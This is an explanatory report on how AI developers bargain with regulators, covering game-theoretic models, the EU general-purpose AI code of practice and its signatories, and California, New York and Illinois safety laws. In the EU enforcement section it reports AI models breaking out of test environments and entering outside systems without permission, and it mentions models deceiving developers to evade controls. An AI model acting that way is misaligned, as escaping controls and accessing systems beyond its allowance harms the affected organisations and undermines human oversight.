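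A high-quality regulator can make caution the better choice for a company facing a reckless rival. Suppose the regulator has a 60% chance of catching a reckless company and then slows it to half the speed of a careful one. Against a reckless rival, being careful is now worth 39 and being reckless about 25. A high-quality regulator has to spend 1 on staff and tools, while a low-quality regulator spends nothing and catches nobody. The companies can tell which type a regulator is, but the government cannot tell in advance.

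The paper compares two ways of paying regulators 1.2 per company. A *bounty incentive* pays a regulator only when it catches a reckless company. A *vigilant incentive* pays unless the government discovers that the regulator missed a reckless company.

| What the companies do | Bounty: high-quality regulator | Bounty: low-quality regulator | Vigilant: high-quality regulator | Vigilant: low-quality regulator |
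|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take care only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always take care | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take care | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Under the bounty, regulators are paid for catching reckless companies, so a good regulator that deters recklessness loses money. Regulators then stop investing, and companies become reckless again. Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator earns 0.2 from companies that respond to it, while a bad one loses its payment.

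Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly copied their more successful peers. Vigilant incentives led many, but not all, regulators to invest. After companies had been careful for a while, a regulator could save money by cutting its quality, as the payoff of 1.2 in the table suggests. Companies could then become reckless again.

The paper also compares this market of private regulators with a government agency that has the same chance of catching reckless companies. The agency deters more recklessness but also punishes companies where the risk is low and society would prefer faster progress. Private regulators give up in those cases because they cannot earn enough. This comparison assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. When the paper adds large harms to other people, excessive regulation matters much less, so the case for private regulators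 over a government agency is probably weaker for the most dangerous systems.

In one model, companies must hire a private regulator and cannot leave or negotiate. The government must also have enough technical expertise of its own to discover what the regulator missed.

### Depending on the industry's expertise

A government may lack the expertise to regulate AI. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), which is not specifically about AI, models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate a company. Only the company understands what different policies would do, and the agency can learn this only by watching how the company regulates itself. In the model, the rules move closer to what the company wants as the subject becomes more complex.

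An agency that is likely to make mistakes in writing its own rule may do better to adopt a developer's existing testing practice, even if that practice favours the developer. In a simplified example with invented numbers, adopting the practice gives the agency a loss of 20. Writing its own rule gives it no loss if the rule works and a loss of 100 if it goes wrong. If the chance of a mistake is 10%, the expected loss is 10, so the agency writes its own rule. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is 40, so the agency adopts the developer's practice. The developer can then shift that practice further in its own favour, until the agency's loss from adopting it is nearly 40.

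McCarty also finds that the company regulates itself less when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use that work against it. For example, a developer that invents a good test for dangerous capabilities may give the agency the means to impose a stricter rule. An agency that disagrees with the industry therefore has less of this work to learn from.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes to begin the supervision of AI laboratories with contracts, but acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. The supervisor would depend on the laboratory for access and for help understanding what it sees, and many qualified staff would have worked for a laboratory or expect to. A laboratory ordered to stop could also withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. The paper concludes that lasting oversight will need legislation.

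Regulators may not be able to solve this problem by getting more access, because developers may not grant it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies regulators that can test a model only from outside and have to prove that it breaks the rules. It works out when such a regulator can design rules that achieve their purpose. Roughly, any mixture of two patterns of test results that count as violations must also count as a violation. This condition limits what rules can achieve for a regulator that knows less than the company, however firmly the regulator enforces them.

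### What direct bargaining would change

The models give companies several ways to resist, but none of the regulators in them negotiates the rules with a developer.

| Model | Who moves first | How a company can resist | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Regulator | Drop out | Everyone knows the costs and revenue |
| Zhang and colleagues | Company or regulator, depending on the use | Respond to the rule, or act before it | The leader can predict the follower's response |
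| Lancieri and colleagues | Government | Move the work abroad or leave | Governments may struggle to detect evasion |
| Bova and colleagues | Private regulator, once the government has set the payment | Be reckless when the regulator is weak | Companies can judge a regulator's quality; the government cannot |
| McCarty | Legislature | Do less self-regulation | The company knows more than the agency |

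More recent work also covers bargaining between companies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), model providers bargain with the firms that use their models. An extension lets those firms switch to another provider or an open-weight model, which improves their outside option.

Laufer and colleagues' model can be extended to illustrate what direct bargaining might change, although their paper does not do this. Suppose the regulator wants as much safety as possible, and the two companies share the work and revenue equally. At a safety level of s, their combined profit is s − s²/2. A regulator that can impose any rule would choose a level of almost 2, where the companies make almost no profit but stay in the market.

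If the regulator has to bargain with the companies as a group, then under Nash's rule, the agreed level is the one that maximises the two sides' gains multiplied together. If there is no product without an agreement, and the regulator values that outcome at zero, the agreed level is about 1.33. If the companies can instead carry on unregulated, safety without an agreement will be 0.5 and their combined profit 0.375, and the agreed level falls to about 1.17.

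A regulator with the same aims and information gets very different rules depending on what happens if talks fail. If it can keep a product off the market until it agrees to the terms, it has much more bargaining power than if failed talks mean there is no rule. It would have even more if it saw the product's absence as perfectly safe rather than as a loss.

### Refusing because of the next regulator

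A developer may refuse a rule it could easily afford because it expects other governments to copy the rule. Suppose a developer earns 100 in each of five countries, and one of them proposes a rule that would cost 30 to follow. If no other country would copy the rule, the developer should accept it, since leaving would cost 100. But if the other four would adopt the rule after seeing the developer comply, complying would cost 150 in total. If leaving would stop the rule from spreading, the developer should leave whenever it thinks the chance of the other four copying the rule is above about 58%.

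A regulator can have the same reason to turn down a lenient deal, since other developers may ask for equal treatment. The models above mostly treat each rule as a separate decision, so they leave this out. The global game of Lancieri and colleagues comes closest because its governments react to one another, but its companies leave because of the costs they face, not to influence the next government.

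The models also leave out the loss of legitimacy from joining a process that favours the other side. They do not include a government that needs a developer's product for its own work and so would suffer if the developer refused the government's terms.

### Predictions that could be checked

Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that developers will put less safety work into their general-purpose models after a government imposes weak rules on specialists alone. The effect should be larger for developers that take a larger share of the revenue. A researcher could compare developers' safety tests and spending before and after such a law, but one law's effect is hard to isolate because developers often sell the same model in many countries. Lobbying by developers for rules on specialists would be weaker evidence for the model, since most companies prefer rules that apply to someone else. Stronger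 evidence would be that developers accepted a minimum standard for themselves only when specialists had to meet one too.

Researchers could test McCarty's result by comparing official rules with the safety policies that companies had published beforehand. If it holds, the two should be most alike on subjects where the agency has few experts of its own. But a regulator may also copy a company's practice because it is good, so a better test would be whether the rules move away from company practice after an agency hires more experts.

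A government could test Bova and colleagues' prediction in an experiment by paying some private auditors by bounty and others by vigilant incentives. If the prediction is right, the bounty group should invest less as the companies it checks become safer. Researchers could test the game of Lancieri and colleagues by comparing companies under the same law. Companies with expensive data centres in the country should comply more often than those that can serve it from abroad, and evasion should fall once a government shows that it will enforce its rules beyond its borders.

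## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: who signed and who refused

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers all the main AI developers that sell there, which allows a comparison of how they respond to the same law. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice to accompany the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed one of its three chapters.

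### The Act and the code

The Act applies to every company that provides a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the company signs the code. Signing changes only how a provider shows that it complies. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which covers all providers. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55, which covers the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties from the Commission's guidelines:

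| Part of the Act | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | All providers | Keep technical documentation; tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce risks; record and report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from attack |

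Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. That limit matters to Meta, which has released many of its models for anyone to download.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines did not begin until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the Commission's timetable.

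The European Commission's *Article 101*, a web page showing the law as amended to 27 July 2026, gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's global annual turnover. If €15 million is higher, that is the maximum instead, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). This applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Meta's 2025 revenue was over $200 billion, according to the Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so its maximum fine is more than $6 billion.

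### Bargaining over the law and the drafts

The code exists partly because of an argument over the Act. In November 2023, when the Act was nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models (roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models) should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The French and German governments wanted these companies to succeed, which gave the companies some structural power in addition to their lobbying. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties and got them in December, but the Act stated the duties in general terms and left the detail to a code that developers would help to write.

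Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July.

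The list of systemic risks that providers must assess got shorter during drafting. The early drafts required every provider of an advanced model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved it to a second list, of risks that providers might consider. In the final text, providers must always assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but they decide which of those count as systemic.

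The final code still requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to have independent evaluators test it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could be large, since few organisations can test these models and a developer has little reason to search hard.

Developers therefore got some of what they wanted by taking part in the drafting, though it is hard to say how much their own arguments achieved, because governments and many other groups were also pressing the drafters. They could not have escaped the duties by letting the talks fail, because the Act as adopted allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The Commission also needed the developers, since a code that no major company signed would have been little use to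 it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She meant this as a reason to sign, though people worried about the companies' influence could also quote it in support of their complaint.

### What signing offered and what it cost

About 26 companies were on the first list of signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list later had 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Several small firms were no longer listed, but all the large developers that signed in 2025 still were.

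For these companies the main attraction was predictability. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the code. A signatory therefore knows in advance what the Commission will check, while a company that designs its own way of complying has to wait to learn whether the Commission accepts it. According to its *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission would also treat a signatory as acting in good faith even if the company had not put every measure in place at once.

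Signing may also reduce fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine, according to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The article does not give the size of any reduction.

Signatories also have some say in how the code develops. They have a taskforce to help apply the code consistently, chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission will show them any new version and invite them to sign it, which gives them a chance to comment but no veto. A signatory can decline a new version, and it can withdraw from the code at any time.

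In return, signatories must follow the code. Those developing the most advanced models must give the AI Office a written safety framework and a report on each model, and arrange the outside testing described above. The Commission can also hold signatories to a detailed public standard. The extra work was probably modest for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they had already published safety frameworks. But Meta had published one too, so having a framework does not explain who signed.

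### Meta's refusal and xAI's single chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", the marketing news site PPC Land reported. The Commission was offering the code as a source of legal certainty, so Meta and the Commission disagreed about its main benefit.

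The companies that signed and those that refused could both have had good reasons. A company that follows the code can be fairly sure of satisfying the Commission. But if the code requires more than the law does, a company that signs takes on extra obligations without knowing how strictly the Commission will interpret them.

Refusing to sign also had drawbacks. Paul Weiss, an American law firm, summed up the Commission's guidelines for its clients as "The Code is King". According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that does not sign has to report what it is doing instead and explain why that is enough, for example in a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

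xAI took a middle course, which the rules allow. It signed the safety and security chapter and left out the other two, whose rules it considered harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). For transparency and copyright it has to show compliance in its own way, just as Meta does for everything. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that a company that declines to sign loses the legal certainty a signatory gets, and by splitting the code xAI lost it for two chapters instead of three.

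xAI could apply the rule for taking part to each chapter separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety chapter is worth 10 to a developer, the transparency chapter −4 and the copyright chapter −9. If the developer had to accept all three or none, it would refuse, because the total is −3. If it can choose, it signs only the safety chapter and gains 10, and the Commission gets one signature instead of none. The drawback is that a company that would have accepted the whole package can now leave out the chapters it dislikes, although so far only xAI has used the option.

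Chinese developers mostly stayed out. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The American government objected to the whole exercise. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is some evidence against that, although the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines did put pressure on companies to sign.

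### Why refusing was cheap at first

The Act's duties began before enforcement did, which affected the value of signing the code. Suppose that obeying the Act costs a developer 50 a year whether it signs or not. The code's additional measures cost a signatory 10, while a company that refuses spends 4 on its gap analysis and answering extra questions. In the first year the Commission cannot fine anyone, so signing costs 60 and refusing costs 54.

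Fines are possible from August 2026. If a signatory has a 1% chance of a fine of 200 and a company that refused has a 3% chance of a fine of 300, the expected fines bring the total cost of signing to 62 and of refusing to 63. With these invented figures, the developer should refuse in 2025 and sign in 2026. The Commission set no deadline for signing, so a developer that waited lost little except a year on the taskforce.

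Meta had still not signed when the Commission's new powers were about to begin, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It may have thought that refusing would add little to its risk of a fine, or that the code's additional measures would cost a great deal. Signing a year later would also have been embarrassing, because Meta had attacked the code in public.

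### Changes to the law

Refusing to sign could still have helped a company if the EU had later weakened the rules. The EU did amend the Act through the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. But the main relief was a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses rather than models and were about to take effect. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

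The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers. The Omnibus increased those powers in one respect by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

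The consumer organisation BEUC said the deal weakened important protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed chance to simplify further, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Industry got a long delay, but Meta's refusal to sign the code probably wasn't the reason, since the delay concerned other rules and helped companies of every kind, including signatories.

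### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way.

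One set of requests asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected the models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. A second set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that these recipients had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. She did not name any of the companies.

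If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

The most serious cases so far involve two companies that signed the code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations without permission. KultureGeek reports that this happened because a configuration error at a testing partner gave the Claude models a real connection instead of a simulated one.

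Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and that was still the position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

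Any case will depend partly on the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so several lawyers doubt that it applies. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks from developing those models as well as from selling them. If the Commission loses this argument, it will have little control over what developers do inside their laboratories before release, whether or not they signed the code.

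### Has signing made a difference?

| | Companies that signed in full | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | Through the code | Through the code for safety; by other means for transparency and copyright | By other means |
| Treatment the Commission announced in 2025 | Checks focused on the code | Checks focused on the code for safety only | A report on its own measures; possibly more requests and evaluations |
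| Formal AI Act proceedings by 6 December 2026 | None opened; reportedly planned for OpenAI and Anthropic | None announced | None announced |

Based on the table, signing does not at first appear to have helped companies. The two developers closest to a formal case both signed, and the one that refused has faced no public action under the Act.

But that comparison is weak, because most leading developers signed. Suppose eight developers have models that could break out of a test, and six of them signed. If the first two developers to have an incident are random, both will be signatories about 54% of the time (6/8 × 5/7). The Commission would also have found it hard to ignore two hacks that the companies themselves had made public. A fair comparison needs an incident of the same kind at a company that refused to sign.

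The August 2026 requests would be better evidence if the Commission named the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received none because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them in the preceding months. That fits the promise of fewer questions for companies the AI Office already understands. However, the companies that talk to the AI Office may not be the same ones that signed the code, and a developer might get most of the benefit without signing if it responds to the office's inquiries.

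The code also does not protect companies from other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Musk's social network X under the Digital Services Act, after sexualised images made with xAI's Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In December it made a preliminary finding against Meta under the same law over scam advertisements, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of revenue. Neither case concerns the code, and it would be wrong to count the Meta case as punishment for refusing to sign, since that investigation began in 2024.

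### Was the EU the stronger side?

On paper, the EU had a much stronger bargaining position than the companies. It had already passed a binding law, and it controls access to a market of some 450 million people. Developers that refused the code still had to meet the law's duties unless they kept their models out of Europe, as Meta has done with some releases. Keeping all its models out would have been costly for a developer, and Meta did not threaten to do this when it refused the code.

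The Commission's weaknesses are in carrying out the law. A Council of the EU document from July 2026 acknowledges that the most advanced AI capabilities mainly come from outside the EU, so European governments that want the technology depend on companies they also regulate. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff that month, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more.

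Pressure from Washington makes a large fine riskier for the Commission. After it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission went ahead with that fine knowing Trump's views, which suggests its threats against American companies are at least partly credible. But it could expect further retaliation for each new fine, and Bloomberg notes that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions again.

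Campaigners worry that the Commission will be reluctant to use its new enforcement powers. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to its leaders, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve" and arguing that the system would lose credibility if deserved penalties were not imposed. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". This is the reputation argument from bargaining theory. The Commission's account puts more weight on cooperation, and an official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

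As of December 2026, Meta had won no concessions by refusing to sign and had faced no known penalty. The theory predicts the lack of concessions quite well. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the code as adequate two weeks after Meta rejected it. They had no need to improve the terms, because nearly all the other large Western developers had signed and the Act bound Meta anyway. Unlike the most effective election boycotts, Meta's absence did not stop the process from working. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also refused, the Commission would have had to choose between rewriting the code and imposing its own rules.

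The lack of a penalty for refusing to sign is harder to interpret. It may mean that refusing has few consequences, in which case signatories took on extra work for little return and some might leave. It may also be because the Commission's powers were only four months old and it had fined nobody under the rules for general-purpose models. A first fine against a signatory would give other developers better information, because the Commission would have to take the company's commitments under the code into account, and its reasoning could show how much signing helps a developer.

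## State AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Meta could refuse the EU's code but was still subject to the law behind it. American states that want to oversee AI developers must first pass a law, and companies can lobby against it, threaten to leave or ask Congress to override it. The state often has less power than the companies and may have to choose between a weakened law and no law.

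California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a much lighter one, SB 53. New York and Illinois then adopted similar laws, and Illinois included the yearly audits that California had dropped.

### SB 1047 and the companies' demands

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on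 infrastructure.

Most large developers opposed the bill. Google told lawmakers it would make California one of the world's worst places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta objected to having to meet standards that did not exist yet, and to duties it called unrealistic for companies that release their models openly. OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because the risks concerned national security. It also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

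In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) instead offered to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted developers to decide what went into their own safety plans, and the state to punish them only for failing to publish or follow a plan, lying about it, or creating an imminent danger. Under its proposal, a developer with a poor plan would be more likely to be liable for the damage if a catastrophe happened.

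Legislators made some of the changes in August. They dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let courts consider the quality of a developer's plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of large customers. In a second letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway to what the company had proposed and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

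The concessions did not win over the bill's other critics. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill.

### Threats to leave and structural power

California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren warned in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, as Meta had done with some models in Europe. Fortune reported that when OpenAI also suggested companies would leave, Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. He added that the exodus companies had predicted over the state's 2018 privacy law never happened.

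A developer can't credibly threaten to move its headquarters or stop serving Californians as a way to avoid this law. If it moved, it would pay for the move and still have to comply, as in the earlier game about evading a rule. If it stopped serving Californians, it would probably lose far more than compliance would cost.

But a state can lose investment even if no company carries out a threat. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because governments depend on it for jobs and growth. If a policy makes investment less attractive, companies invest less, and voters blame the government. Officials who expect this will avoid the policy even if nobody lobbies them. This is the *structural power* described at the start of this reference. A company that threatens to leave is deliberately using the same dependence.

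Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business lobbying works less well when voters care strongly about an issue. Companies tend to win on technical questions that few voters follow, because politicians rely on the industry's expertise and risk little by agreeing with it.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That fits Lindblom's argument, but it doesn't prove that fear of losing them caused the veto. Newsom gave other reasons. He said the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also said rules should rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

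Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 focused on large models can't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, because SB 53 has the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on an even smaller group of companies. His demand for evidence is a better explanation, since by then he had an expert report. But the new bill was also much less burdensome for the industry, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

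### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its leaders was the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, assessments by outside experts, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations. This improved his bargaining position, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had asked for. But it also limited what Wiener could demand. For example, the new bill required developers only to disclose whether they could shut their models down, not to have that ability, and the final law left out even the disclosure requirement.

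The July 2025 version of SB 53 still included yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but they were gone by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among more than a dozen changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covers. The final changes appeared in print only days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Culpepper would expect business to do well in this sort of quiet, technical bargaining.

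The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) shows how much of the earlier bill had disappeared:

| Term | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | No such duty and no limit on release |
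| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | No requirement |
| Disclosure | Published safety plan and audit report; signed statement of compliance for the attorney general | Published safety framework; report on each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
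| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. However, SB 1047 would have allowed these fines only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for failing to publish or follow its framework, even if no harm results.

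SB 53 also requires far fewer incident reports. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers theft or loss of control only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, but SB 53 would probably require one only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

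Much of SB 53 resembles Anthropic's letter of July 2024. Developers write their own frameworks, the deadline for reports is 15 days, cloud companies don't have to check their customers, and the whistleblower rules leave out contractors. Anthropic supported the bill. The similarities don't prove that its letter shaped the bill, since other companies and the expert report recommended similar rules.

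SB 53 is even lighter than Anthropic's proposal in one important respect, since it does not make developers with inadequate plans share liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. The law does require companies to follow whatever plan they publish.

Wiener may still have been right to accept. Suppose a strict law is worth 100 to a sponsor, a light law 40 and no law 0. If the governor would sign the strict bill 20% of the time and the light one 90% of the time, the light bill is worth 36 on average and the strict one 20. A light law may also do harm by leading people to think the problem is solved. In this example, the sponsor would do better to hold out for the strict bill only if that harm were greater than about 18 on the same scale.

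The estimate also depends on what the light law leads to. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law may be worth more than 40 if other states add to it, and less if they treat it as the most any state should ask for.

### New York's late rewrite

California's law at first limited how strict New York's would be. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

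Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it largely on California's model. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed amendments, so the governor can bargain over the text even after both houses have voted. If legislators had refused, Hochul would probably have vetoed the bill. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

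New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same as in SB 1047. A developer that uses a single procedure nationwide now has to meet New York's deadline, so California has in effect regained the deadline it gave up.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. The main addition is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

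| Term | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Accounts differ on auditing under New York's law. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in it, but WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that developers need a single audit when they become large enough to be covered.

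The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Legislators kept the audits but postponed them from 2027 to 2028, clarified who could carry them out and what they should cover, and added protections for trade secrets. They also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

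Audits became acceptable partly because more people could do them. In July 2025 California's legislators thought the industry might need until 2030. Less than a year later, Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, told colleagues that small specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work.

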